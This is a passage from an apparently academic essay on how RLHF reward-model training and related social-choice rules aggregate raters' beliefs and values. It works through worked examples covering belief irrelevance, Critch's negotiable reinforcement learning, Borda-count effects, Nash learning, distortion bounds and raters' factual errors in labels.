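The developer could instead keep equal weights on the raters' values and give rater 7's probabilities a weight of 0.9 in a shared belief:

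| | Drug (rest scores 0.5) | Terse note | Warm note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on everything | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 on all of rater 7's preferences | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 on rater 7's probabilities only | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

Giving better predictors more weight only on the probabilities corrects the advice about the drug without affecting the notes. Like other rules that combine a shared belief with fixed weights on values, this rule satisfies belief irrelevance but not the full Pareto principle.

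Giving rater 7 extra weight only on medical prompts would protect the thank-you note, but medical prompts involve tastes too. Rater 7 might particularly dislike scars and value an operation at 0.4, while the others value it at 0.9. The operation would then score 0.85 with equal weights, but only 0.45 with a weight of 0.9 on rater 7, and rest would win.

Belief irrelevance does not require equal weights. A developer could give rater 7 a weight of 0.9 for holding a pharmacist's license, and keep it there whatever rater 7 came to believe. This would satisfy the axiom, and the terse note would still win. Anonymity, the requirement that names don't matter, rules out such a fixed privilege. Kurata and Nakamura show that under anonymity, belief irrelevance and their three basic axioms, swapping two people's utilities cannot change an act's score. A developer who objects to the pharmacist's influence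 over thank-you notes therefore needs both anonymity and belief irrelevance.

### Weights that vary with the belief profile

Sprumont's rules from 2018 and 2019 let the weights on people change with their beliefs. The 2019 rules, which are a form of relative utilitarianism, add up utilities:

score of f = w_1(p) × U\*\_1(f) + … + w_n(p) × U\*\_n(f)

The 2018 rules multiply them, as in the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining:

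score of f = U\*\_1(f)^w_1(p) × … × U\*\_n(f)^w_n(p)

In both formulas, p is the belief profile and the weights add up to one. The weights may depend on people's beliefs but not on how people value the outcomes.

Sprumont's weights can still depend on beliefs because none of the 2018 axioms connects one belief profile with another. Sprumont does not argue that better-informed people deserve more weight. The axioms are a weak Pareto principle, continuity and independence of harmless expansions. Under the last, adding an outcome that everyone finds at least as good as their own previous worst must not change society's ranking of the acts that were already available, even if the new outcome becomes somebody's best. Beliefs stay the same throughout, so the proof can find the weights for each belief profile separately, and they can be entirely different from one profile to the next.

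Sprumont motivates the third axiom with two patients who have different diseases, A and B. Each values a good treatment for their own disease at 0.5 and an excellent one at 1. An equally weighted sum of their utilities ranks a good treatment for A alone and a good treatment for B alone equally. If an excellent treatment for B turns out to be impossible, a good one becomes the second patient's best outcome, so its normalized utility rises to 1 and the sum favors treating B. Ranking the two good treatments would therefore require knowing whether excellent ones are possible.

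The product avoids this because it needs only each person's worst outcome, which is given a utility of 0. Doubling one person's utilities multiplies every act's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Sprumont shows that the axioms require society's ranking to stay the same under any such rescaling, and that only a weighted product meets this requirement while remaining continuous and respecting the Pareto principle.

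Multiplying does not remove the problem with belief-dependent weights. With equal weights, the product for raters 1 and 2 is 0.49 for the operation and 0.5 for rest, so rest wins. If rater 1 gets a weight of 0.9 for doing well on a drug quiz, the operation scores 0.73 and wins, although the quiz had nothing to do with scars.

Two further conditions, anonymity and state neutrality, narrow the choice of weights but do not force them to be equal. State neutrality says that the labels of the states shouldn't matter, so if the states are rearranged in everyone's preferences, society's ranking must change in the same way. In Sprumont's example, which he does not recommend, each person's weight is proportional to the number of people who share their belief. If two raters give a drug an 80% chance and a third gives it 30%, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the third rater changes their estimate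 to 80%, everyone has a weight of one third. The third rater's taste in thank-you notes would then count for more because they had joined the majority about a drug.

Weights based on accuracy do not even satisfy state neutrality. If "the drug works" and "the drug does not work" are swapped in everyone's beliefs, rater 7, who gave the drug a 20% chance, now gives it 80%. The other nine now give it 20% and are correct, so the large weights move to them. State-neutral weights can depend on patterns of agreement, but not on who is right. To reward accuracy, a developer needs the right answer from an outside source, and a developer who already has the drug's success rate can put it straight into the shared belief. Testing raters is more useful when their answers to settled questions help predict whether they will be right about unsettled ones. Even then, it supports giving weight only to their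 forecasts, preferably with separate weights for each subject, as in Hill's method of pooling confidence.

### How fixed weights come to depend on beliefs

Weights that ignore beliefs at the start can still come to depend on them if society plans ahead. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers a machine that acts for two principals, such as people, companies or countries, with different values and beliefs. Before the machine observes anything, the principals must agree on a policy, which specifies what the machine will do after each possible observation. Critch assumes they want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy could make one principal better off without making the other worse off.

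The theorem follows in three steps. First, each policy gives a pair of expected utilities, one for each principal, computed with that principal's own beliefs. The machine can also choose between policies at random before it starts, so any mixture of two achievable pairs is achievable too, and the pairs form a convex region. Every Pareto-optimal policy lies on the edge of this region and therefore maximizes

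w_1 × E_1[u_1] + w_2 × E_2[u_2]

for some nonnegative weights that add up to one. E_1 is an expectation under the beliefs of principal 1, and E_2 under those of principal 2.

Next, split each expectation according to what the machine might observe. If P_i(o) is the probability that principal i gives to observation o, the total becomes

the sum, over all observations o, of [w_1 × P_1(o) × E_1[u_1 | o] + w_2 × P_2(o) × E_2[u_2 | o]]

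Finally, the policy can specify a different action for each observation, so it maximizes the total by maximizing each bracket separately. Once the machine has observed o, it therefore acts as if principal i had the weight

w_i × P_i(o) / (w_1 × P_1(o) + w_2 × P_2(o))

If both principals gave o the same probability, it cancels out and the weights don't change, which is Harsanyi's case. Otherwise, the principal who thought o more likely gets more weight. With equal starting weights and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. A second observation with the same probabilities would move them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a third to about 0.98 and 0.02. Critch's full theorem covers any number of steps and accounts for how the machine's earlier actions affect what it later observes.

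In the operation example, this weighting can make the choice between a scar and a week in bed depend on a trial of an unrelated drug. Suppose raters 1 and 2 are the principals and start with equal weights. Rater 1 gives the trial an 80% chance of success, and rater 2 gives it 20%. If the trial succeeds, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, so the operation scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7 and beats rest. If it fails, the weights are reversed, so the operation scores 0.4 and rest wins.

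Both raters could have reason to agree to this plan. Given their own beliefs, rater 1 expects a value of 0.74 from it and rater 2 expects 0.46, compared with 0.65 and 0.40 from tossing a coin between the operation and rest. Critch describes such a policy as settling a bet. Rater 1 gets more say if the trial succeeds and less if it fails, and each rater thinks the odds are favorable.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use an example to show why fixed weights cannot produce the same behavior. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from splitting it.

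Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum with a fixed weight r on Alice and 1 − r on Bob. Giving Alice everything scores 30r, giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r), and sharing scores 20. The robot gives Alice the whole cake only if r is at least two thirds, and Bob the whole cake only if r is at most one third. No single value of r allows both, so the robot's weights have to change with the color of the cake.

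Belief irrelevance allows society to agree to the bet. On the 0–1 scale the bet is worth 0.9 to both Alice and Bob and sharing is worth about 0.67, so every relative fair rule chooses the bet in advance, with fixed weights. But if society applied relative utilitarianism with equal weights again after seeing a red cake, it would share the cake, because sharing would score 0.67 and giving Alice everything would score 0.5. To carry out the bet, the robot has to follow the earlier plan instead of society's current ranking of sure outcomes. A developer can therefore adopt a rule that satisfies belief irrelevance and still end up with a system whose choices between sure outcomes reward good forecasters.

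### Whether raters should be held to such a bet

Critch's strongest argument for shifting the weights is that each principal prefers the plan that does so, and by refusing they would be turning it down. Critch also has a practical concern that two countries that can't agree on how to share a powerful AI system may race to build separate ones, with less time to make them safe. Terms that look better to both sides make sharing more likely.

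However, the bet is attractive only because the principals disagree. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each expects a priority of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, although the two priorities must add up to one. Similarly, Alice and Bob expect 54 units of value between them from a cake that gives them 30 if one person takes it all and 40 if they share it. Like the duel, this is spurious unanimity. Alice prefers the bet only if she thinks a red cake is more than two-thirds likely, and Bob only if he thinks it is less than one-third likely, so they could not both prefer it if they held the same belief.

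Critch's theorem assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and have decided not to change their own. Adults who understand the odds may still be entitled to bet, but rater 2, labeling alone, doesn't know that rater 1 disagrees about the trial, and might change their mind on learning why. Critch acknowledges that if Alice knew that Bob had seen evidence she hadn't, she would want to learn from it, and might even give up some control over the machine to do so.

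In any case, raters have not agreed to a bet. They have no reason to expect from the task of comparing responses that a wrong guess about a drug will reduce their influence over how AI systems write thank-you notes. Even real principals who make such an agreement may regret it, and Critch and Russell note that it works only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after the bets have been settled.

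Pareto optimality also guarantees very little. Critch points out that a policy of serving one principal and ignoring the other is Pareto optimal, so the starting weights need a separate justification. Critch also warns that principals may misstate their beliefs to gain influence. For example, a rater who thinks a trial is equally likely to succeed or fail, but has much more at stake if it succeeds, could claim to be 90% sure of success in order to gain priority if it does succeed.

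The most serious objection is that a rater who predicts worse also loses influence over which values are pursued. Critch observes that the weights behave like a belief that either principal 1 is right about both the world and values, or principal 2 is. Evidence about the world then counts as evidence about whose values to pursue. Critch says many would call this a category mistake, though he suggests it might resemble the experience of feeling that one has discovered the answer to a moral question. It is hard to defend for raters. If rater 2 is wrong about a trial, that is a reason to doubt rater 2's next forecast, but rater 2 still dislikes scars as much as before. Rater 2 may also stand in for many users who dislike scars and have never made a forecast.

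Applying Critch's arithmetic only to the raters' beliefs keeps its benefit without this side effect. Suppose society starts with an equal mixture of the two raters' beliefs and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. After the trial fails, rater 2's beliefs get a weight of 0.8 and rater 1's get 0.2. These are the same weights as in the theorem, but they now apply only to probabilities. If the raters still give another drug an 80% and a 30% chance of working, society's probability falls from 55% to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, and it recommends rest instead of that drug. The raters' values keep equal weights, so the operation still scores 0.55 and still beats rest. Under this method, Alice and Bob would have to share the cake instead of betting on it.

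## What pooled reward-model training does with raters' beliefs

Ordinary reward-model training uses less information than any of the rules discussed so far. It has only labels, without probabilities, value functions or weights on people. The scores still follow an aggregation rule, the Borda count, which violates belief irrelevance.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not among the reward model's inputs. Its examples include who the rater is, the day of the week, the criterion the rater applied and noise in the rater's judgment. Raters' beliefs also fit the definition.

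Their theorem concerns one prompt with a finite pool of responses. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers a to b. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, c) over the responses c in the pool. The theorem is that Bradley–Terry training scores a above b if and only if a has the higher Borda count. It assumes that raters compare every pair equally often, that labels are unlimited, and that each response can receive any score. Developers may add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

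Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for training without the penalty. At the best fit, nudging a response's score up or down no longer improves the fit. This requires, for every response a,

the average, over all c, of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(c)))) = the average, over all c, of p(a, c)

The left side is the win rate that the formula predicts for a, and the right side is a's actual win rate. If comparing a response with itself counts as half a win, the left side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry.

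A response's Borda count also equals the average, across raters, of the share of responses in the pool that each rater values less. A rater's utilities therefore affect the count only through the ranking they produce. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while a poorer minority has much to gain from it. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, but leaving it out has the higher Borda count. A student who qualified for the grant but wrongly thought otherwise might add another label against mentioning it, and training would count that label like any other.

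Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda count ranks responses by average utility when individual utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response. Factual disagreement violates that condition. For example, a dispute about whether a drug works spreads out raters' utilities for the drug but not for a week of rest.

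### A change of beliefs that reverses two sure outcomes

This example applies the theorem but is not from the paper. A user asks where to go on vacation. Response x recommends a beach trip by train, and response y recommends a mountain trip by train. Both trips are certain to happen. Response f recommends the beach trip with an airline whose staff may go on strike, and response g recommends the mountain trip with the same airline. If the staff strike, the user stays at home.

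Rater 1 values the beach at 1, the mountains at 0.5 and staying at home at 0. Rater 2 values the beach at 0.5, the mountains at 1 and staying at home at 0. Both compare every pair of responses and always choose the one with the higher expected utility. The table gives each response's utility and, in brackets, the number of other responses it beats.

| | x: beach by train | y: mountains by train | f: beach by air | g: mountains by air |
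|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, 80% sure the airline will fly | 1 (3) | 0.5 (1) | 0.8 (2) | 0.4 (0) |
| Rater 2, 20% sure | 0.5 (2) | 1 (3) | 0.1 (0) | 0.2 (1) |
| **Total wins** | **5** | **4** | **2** | **1** |
| Rater 1, 20% sure | 1 (3) | 0.5 (2) | 0.2 (1) | 0.1 (0) |
| Rater 2, 80% sure | 0.5 (1) | 1 (3) | 0.4 (0) | 0.8 (2) |
| **Total wins** | **4** | **5** | **1** | **2** |

The reward model scores the beach trip by train above the mountain trip by train with the first set of beliefs, but below it with the second. Neither rater has changed their mind about beaches or mountains, and a strike would not affect either train journey, so the reversal violates belief irrelevance.

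This happens because uncertain responses take up places in each rater's ranking. Rater 1 always puts x above y. If rater 1 expects the airline to fly, f falls between them, so x is two places above y instead of one. If rater 2 expects the airline to fly, g falls between y and x, so y is two places above x. The Borda count treats a wider gap as a stronger preference, even though the extra place comes only from an opinion about a strike.

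The direct comparison of x and y is a tie in this example, but the problem also occurs without a tie. Suppose 60% of a large group share rater 1's values and the rest share rater 2's. A majority then prefers x to y, and x also has the higher average utility, 0.8 against 0.7. If the first group thinks the airline has a 20% chance of flying and the second thinks it has an 80% chance, y still gets the higher score. Whenever between one third and two thirds of the raters share rater 1's values, swapping the two groups' beliefs reverses the ranking of x and y.

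Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the first set of labels gives x a score about 0.73 higher than y's. With that gap, the formula predicts that 67% of raters prefer x, although the two raters are evenly split. Reinforcement learning can enlarge the gap. In an idealized version that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(k × score), where a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model means a larger k. If the starting model produced x and y equally often and k were 5, the trained model would produce x nearly 40 times as often as y.

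Noise in the labels weakens the effect. Suppose each rater follows their own Bradley–Terry formula and prefers a to b with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(a) − u(b)))), where a higher β means less noise. The lead of x over y, which is one win without noise, falls to about 0.6 at β = 5 and about 0.02 at β = 1. At low β, the curve is almost straight over the relevant range. If it were exactly straight, the rest of the pool would cancel out and the Borda count would rank responses by average utility.

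Near-copies of a response make the effect stronger. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer and that the Borda count is sensitive to them. If the pool contained eight versions of f, rater 1 would put x nine places above y under the first set of beliefs. The reward model would then rank x first if just over 10% of raters were like rater 1 and the rest were like rater 2.

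Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. With the second set of beliefs, rater 1 could label the responses as if the airline were likely to fly. That would move f above y in rater 1's ranking, and x would tie with y at four wins each instead of losing by four to five.

Many developers first take a majority vote on each pair and discard the minority labels. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. This does not restore belief irrelevance either. Suppose three raters value three sure outcomes as follows:

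| | x | y | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rater 9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Rater 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Majorities of raters prefer x to y, y to w and w to x. A fourth response, h, is worth 1 to every rater if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected utility for each rater is the probability that rater gives the event. If raters 8 and 9 give the event a 60% chance and rater 10 gives it 40%, x wins two pairwise contests and y wins one. If raters 9 and 10 swap probabilities, x and y win one each.

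### Methods that do not reduce labels to one score

Several newer methods preserve some of the disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues sort raters into groups and protect the group that does worst (*MaxMin-RLHF*, 2024). Park, Liu and colleagues ask raters for probabilities instead of a single choice (*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, 2024). Munos, Valko and colleagues do not score responses individually (*Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024).

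| Method | What it takes in | What it puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Pooled labels | One score per response |
| Distributional preference learning | Pooled labels | A distribution of scores per response |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Labels that show which rater gave them | One reward model per group, and a language model trained for the worst-off group |
| Opinion pooling | Each rater's probabilities over the answers | One set of probabilities over the answers |
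| Nash learning | Pooled labels | The chance that each response beats each other one, and a language model trained on those chances |

None of these methods records what a rater believes about the facts, so none can identify a conflict as factual.

Distributional preference learning can show that raters disagree about a response. In its simpler version, the model outputs a mean and a variance for each response, and developers fit both to the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The model had no information about which criterion applied. By its estimates, hidden context accounted for 47% of the variation in scores, compared with 11% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 23% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels.

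The paper then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels preferred the unsafe response for 25% of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But this caution would count equally against the drug and the operation, because the utilities of raters 1 and 2 are equally far apart on both.

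MaxMin-RLHF starts with a guess at the number of groups among the raters. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best fits that rater's labels, refits each reward model to its members' labels, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest expected reward among the groups, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's labels but only 42% of the minority's. A language model trained with that reward model beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60%.

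The objective resembles relative maximin, which scores an act by the lowest normalized expected utility, but it compares the fitted rewards without first rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. Labels determine only the differences between scores, so a group whose scores all happened to come out 10 higher would never count as the worst off. The differences are also larger for groups that label more consistently. Without a common scale, the minimum partly reflects how the fitting procedure happened to set each group's scores.

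The groups can reflect both raters' factual beliefs and their values. Chakraborty and colleagues list differences in expertise among the causes of disagreement, but the algorithm sorts raters by their labels alone. On the choice between the drug and rest, it would put rater 1, who is optimistic about the drug, with rater 3, who cannot afford to miss work. Labels on other prompts might separate them, but the algorithm would still not mark either group as misinformed. A group with a false belief about a drug would get the same protection as a group with unusual needs. A change of belief could also move a rater into another group and so change both groups' scores for thank-you notes, which relative maximin would not allow.

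Opinion pooling sounds more promising, because Park and colleagues ask each rater for a "probabilistic opinion". These probabilities, however, are about the answers and not about the world. A rater who puts 60% on one answer and 40% on another is expressing how much they like each. The pooled probability of an answer is proportional to

(P_1(a)^α + P_2(a)^α + … + P_N(a)^α)^(1/α)

where P_i(a) is the probability rater i puts on answer a. As α falls towards minus infinity, the formula uses only the lowest probability any rater gives the answer. At α = 0 it becomes a geometric average, the formula that Dietrich uses for beliefs. Park and colleagues connect it to a family of rules for combining rewards, which runs from the lowest individual reward through the average to the highest. The two approaches agree if raters' probabilities follow the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry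 formula to longer lists, and all raters' rewards have the same lower bound.

If raters 1 and 2 used the Bradley–Terry formula to compare the drug with rest, they would put 57% and 45% on the drug. Raters 3 and 4, who agree about the drug but not about how bad it is to be ill, would report the same figures. Geometric pooling gives 51% for both pairs. Dietrich's method instead applies the formula to the raters' estimates of how likely the drug is to work, which differ for raters 1 and 2 but not for raters 3 and 4.

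Park and colleagues also address dishonest reports. In their example, all raters but one put 20% on the first of two answers, and the last rater puts 60% on it. With α at minus infinity, the pooled figure for that answer is one third, but the last rater can raise it to 60% by claiming 87%. To prevent this, Park and colleagues charge each rater for the loss that their report causes the others. Honest reporting is then the best strategy for raters who care about the charge and about how close the pool is to their true opinion. But an honest rater can still be wrong, because the charge gives raters no reason to check whether the drug works.

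Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. Developers then look for a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a way of responding and try to produce the preferred response. No alternative way of responding beats the equilibrium one more than half the time. Munos and colleagues emphasize that a reward model's scores depend on which responses raters compared, whereas a preference model's estimates essentially do not, because it always receives both responses. Rater 1's opinion of the airline therefore cannot affect the estimate for the two train journeys. If 60% of raters share rater 1's values, the beach trip by train beats every other response under both sets of beliefs, and Nash learning always recommends it.

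Raters' beliefs can still affect the recommendations when majority preferences form a cycle. For raters 8, 9 and 10 with the first set of beliefs, the equilibrium recommends x, w and h a third of the time each and never recommends y. After raters 9 and 10 exchange beliefs, it recommends y, w and h and never x. The preference model's estimate for x against y is the same in both cases, but h does better than y against the rest of the pool in the first case and better than x in the second. Nash learning was not designed to satisfy belief irrelevance, and the axiom does not strictly apply to it because its output is a mixture of responses. Even so, Nash learning does not guarantee that opinions about an uncertain event will have no effect on how often a system recommends x rather than y, which a developer might want.

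### How much average utility training can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility is lost as a result. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of what the trained model produces, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

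In the model, each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and labels pairs using a Bradley–Terry formula based on those utilities, with the same β for all raters. At β = 5, a rater prefers a response worth 1 to one worth 0 about 99% of the time, and a response worth 0.6 to one worth 0.5 about 62% of the time. Comparisons therefore carry some information about how strongly people feel, which noiseless labels do not. But the curve flattens as the difference in utility grows, so the labels understate very strong preferences.

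For instance, suppose β is 5 and about 9% of raters value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 91% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.04. Each pair of responses then splits the raters almost exactly in half, so the labels contain no hint that a is special. Yet a has an average utility of about 0.092, while every other response has about 0.036. If there are many responses, a method can find a only by luck, and it loses a factor of about 2.5. The general formula for this factor is

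D = (β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

No method can guarantee less distortion than D when each rater provides one comparison. With more comparisons per rater, the same limit applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. Nash learning achieves D exactly. Standard training has a distortion of at most D squared if there is no limit on how far the model can move from its starting point.

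| β | Nash learning (D) | Upper limit for standard training (D squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When β is large, standard training's distortion is at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. If training must keep the model close to its starting point, distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose raters mostly compared responses a and b with a third response, c, which the starting model almost never produces. The scores of a and b then mainly reflect how well each did against c, but the trained model still has to choose between a and b. A response that a tiny minority loves can score higher than one with far greater average utility. If developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly instead of independently, distortion can be unlimited even at a fixed β. Nash learning's guarantee holds in all these cases.

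Gölz and colleagues give each rater one utility per response, with no separate belief. If a response depends on disputed facts, that number is most naturally read as the rater's expected utility under their own belief. Average utility is then an ex ante score with equal weights, and a method with no distortion would reproduce its mistakes. For raters 1 and 2, a method that recommends the drug over rest has a distortion of 1, because the drug has the higher average utility by their own estimates. But if the drug works only 20% of the time, a patient with the same values would get an expected utility of 0.2 from it and 0.5 from rest, a 2.5-fold loss that the theory leaves out.

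*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this work to models that can give different people different answers. Its method takes a list of groups that may overlap, such as users with particular settings or stored preferences, and learns a policy that gives each user a mixture of responses depending on the user's groups. With one comparison per rater, the policy's distortion approaches D or better in every group at once. The sampling error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of raters from that group and depends only logarithmically on the number of groups. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

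The guarantee becomes stronger if a group's members agree. The group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all of them have the same favorite response and the model is free to produce it. That is a good result for coffee, where the members may share a taste. But if a group of users seeking medical advice all overestimated a drug, they would also have the same favorite response, and the method would learn to recommend the drug to them.

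### Unanimous preferences that a reward model reverses

The Borda theorem assumes that a reward model can give each response any score. Under that assumption, training on noiseless labels respects the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers a to b, a gets the higher score, because it wins the direct comparison and beats every third response at least as often as b does. Real reward models must score responses that weren't in their training data, so they compute scores from features of the text, which limits the rankings they can produce. Ge and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, even the best-fitting weights can rank b above a when everyone prefers a.

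*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example with only one voter, who gives the first of two features a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to the voter | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

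The voter prefers c to b. If the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1, the best fit to the three comparisons gives the first feature a weight of almost 1 and the second a weight of about 0.06. These weights clearly separate a from the other two responses, which improves the fit more than ranking the close pair b and c correctly would, so the reward model scores b above c. With several voters, the weights need no explicit limit. Where voters disagree, large score differences fit some of their labels very badly, which keeps the weights small.

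Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can still occur with more flexible formulas, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. The voters in their model are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, rather than people, and they remark that a large group of raters is unlikely to be unanimous. The results also assume fixed features, whereas developers usually retrain the language model that produces the features. The proofs do not establish how often the problem occurs.

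One of the three proposed repairs, from Hollender and Kraiczy, changes the data. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction of the feature space equally often, then under their other assumptions a linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference, though it can still contradict a majority preference. Another, from Ge and colleagues, changes the rule. It fills the ranking one place at a time, considering responses in Copeland order and placing a response only if some linear reward could rank it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. This works if every rater's own ranking comes from a linear reward.

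*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead adds a correction to each response's linear score and looks for the smallest total correction that satisfies both unanimous and majority preferences. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but keeps every unanimous preference. The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so a second version also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with labels from individual raters, that linear part violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear model trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry.

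All three repairs enforce unanimity whatever its source. Raters 5 and 6 both prefer the treatment to existing care because they have opposite beliefs about what it does, and a repaired reward model would be certain to rank the treatment higher. An unrepaired model might rank it lower, but only because of the features it happens to use. To treat spurious agreement differently, a method would need to represent raters' probabilities separately from their values. Hollender and Kraiczy's voters, Nasipuri and colleagues' raters, and the raters in the distortion results all lack probabilities over disputed facts. Lang and colleagues include such probabilities in their model of raters who see only part of what an AI system did, but they study how mistaken beliefs distort feedback, not how to pool conflicting beliefs.

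## How false beliefs enter labels and how they might be removed

A comparison between two responses does not show how much of the rater's label comes from belief and how much from value. A developer would need to know this to correct raters' factual mistakes while keeping their values.

### One comparison, two unknowns

Suppose again that a rater values a cure at 1 and harm at 0. Write p for the rater's probability that the drug works and v for the value the rater puts on a week of illness. Response A, the drug, is then worth p to the rater, and response B, rest, is worth v. If the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with noise parameter β, then

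P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(p − v)))

The labels depend only on the difference p − v. Rater 1 (p = 0.8, v = 0.5) and a new rater 11 (p = 0.7, v = 0.4) both have a difference of 0.3, so at β = 5 both prefer the drug about 82% of the time. Suppose a trial then shows that the drug works for 45% of patients. Rater 1 should switch to rest, which they value at 0.5, but rater 11 should stay with the drug, because they value rest at only 0.4. A developer who has only comparisons of A and B can't tell which of these raters produced the labels, so they can't tell what the corrected label should be.

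Comparisons of sure outcomes can separate raters' beliefs from their values. If the developer asks whether a cure is better than a week of illness, the difference in value is 1 − v, which does not depend on p. Rater 1 chooses the cure 92% of the time and rater 11 chooses it 95% of the time. Detecting such a small gap would take hundreds of labels, so a gamble with stated odds is a better question. A gamble with a 50% chance of a cure and a 50% chance of harm is worth 0.5 to both raters, whatever they think of the drug. Rater 1 is indifferent between the gamble and a week of illness, while rater 11 prefers the gamble 62% of the time. Once the developer knows v, they can calculate p from the original labels. If β is also unknown, they can estimate it by asking raters to compare a cure with harm, since that difference in value is 1 by definition.

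The developer could also ask rater 1 for p. If the answer is 80%, the difference of 0.3 in the labels implies that v is 0.5. This takes one question instead of a hundred comparisons, but it works only if the rater's answer is the probability they used when labeling. Both methods also assume that facts and values can be cleanly separated, which is not true of every dispute.

### Measuring factual errors in labels

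The problem matters more if raters often get the facts wrong, and an early experiment suggested that they do, especially when a response sounds confident. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked which responses contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves.

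| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers' rate of factual errors | Researchers' rate of factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. They reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Length does not explain this, although the cautious responses were shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' judgments are not a perfect standard, since they knew what they were testing.

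Hosking and colleagues also found signs of the reverse effect, in which a poor overall impression of a response makes raters believe that its facts are wrong. They sometimes showed raters a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. A developer who asks raters for p directly may therefore get answers that already reflect how much the raters like the response.

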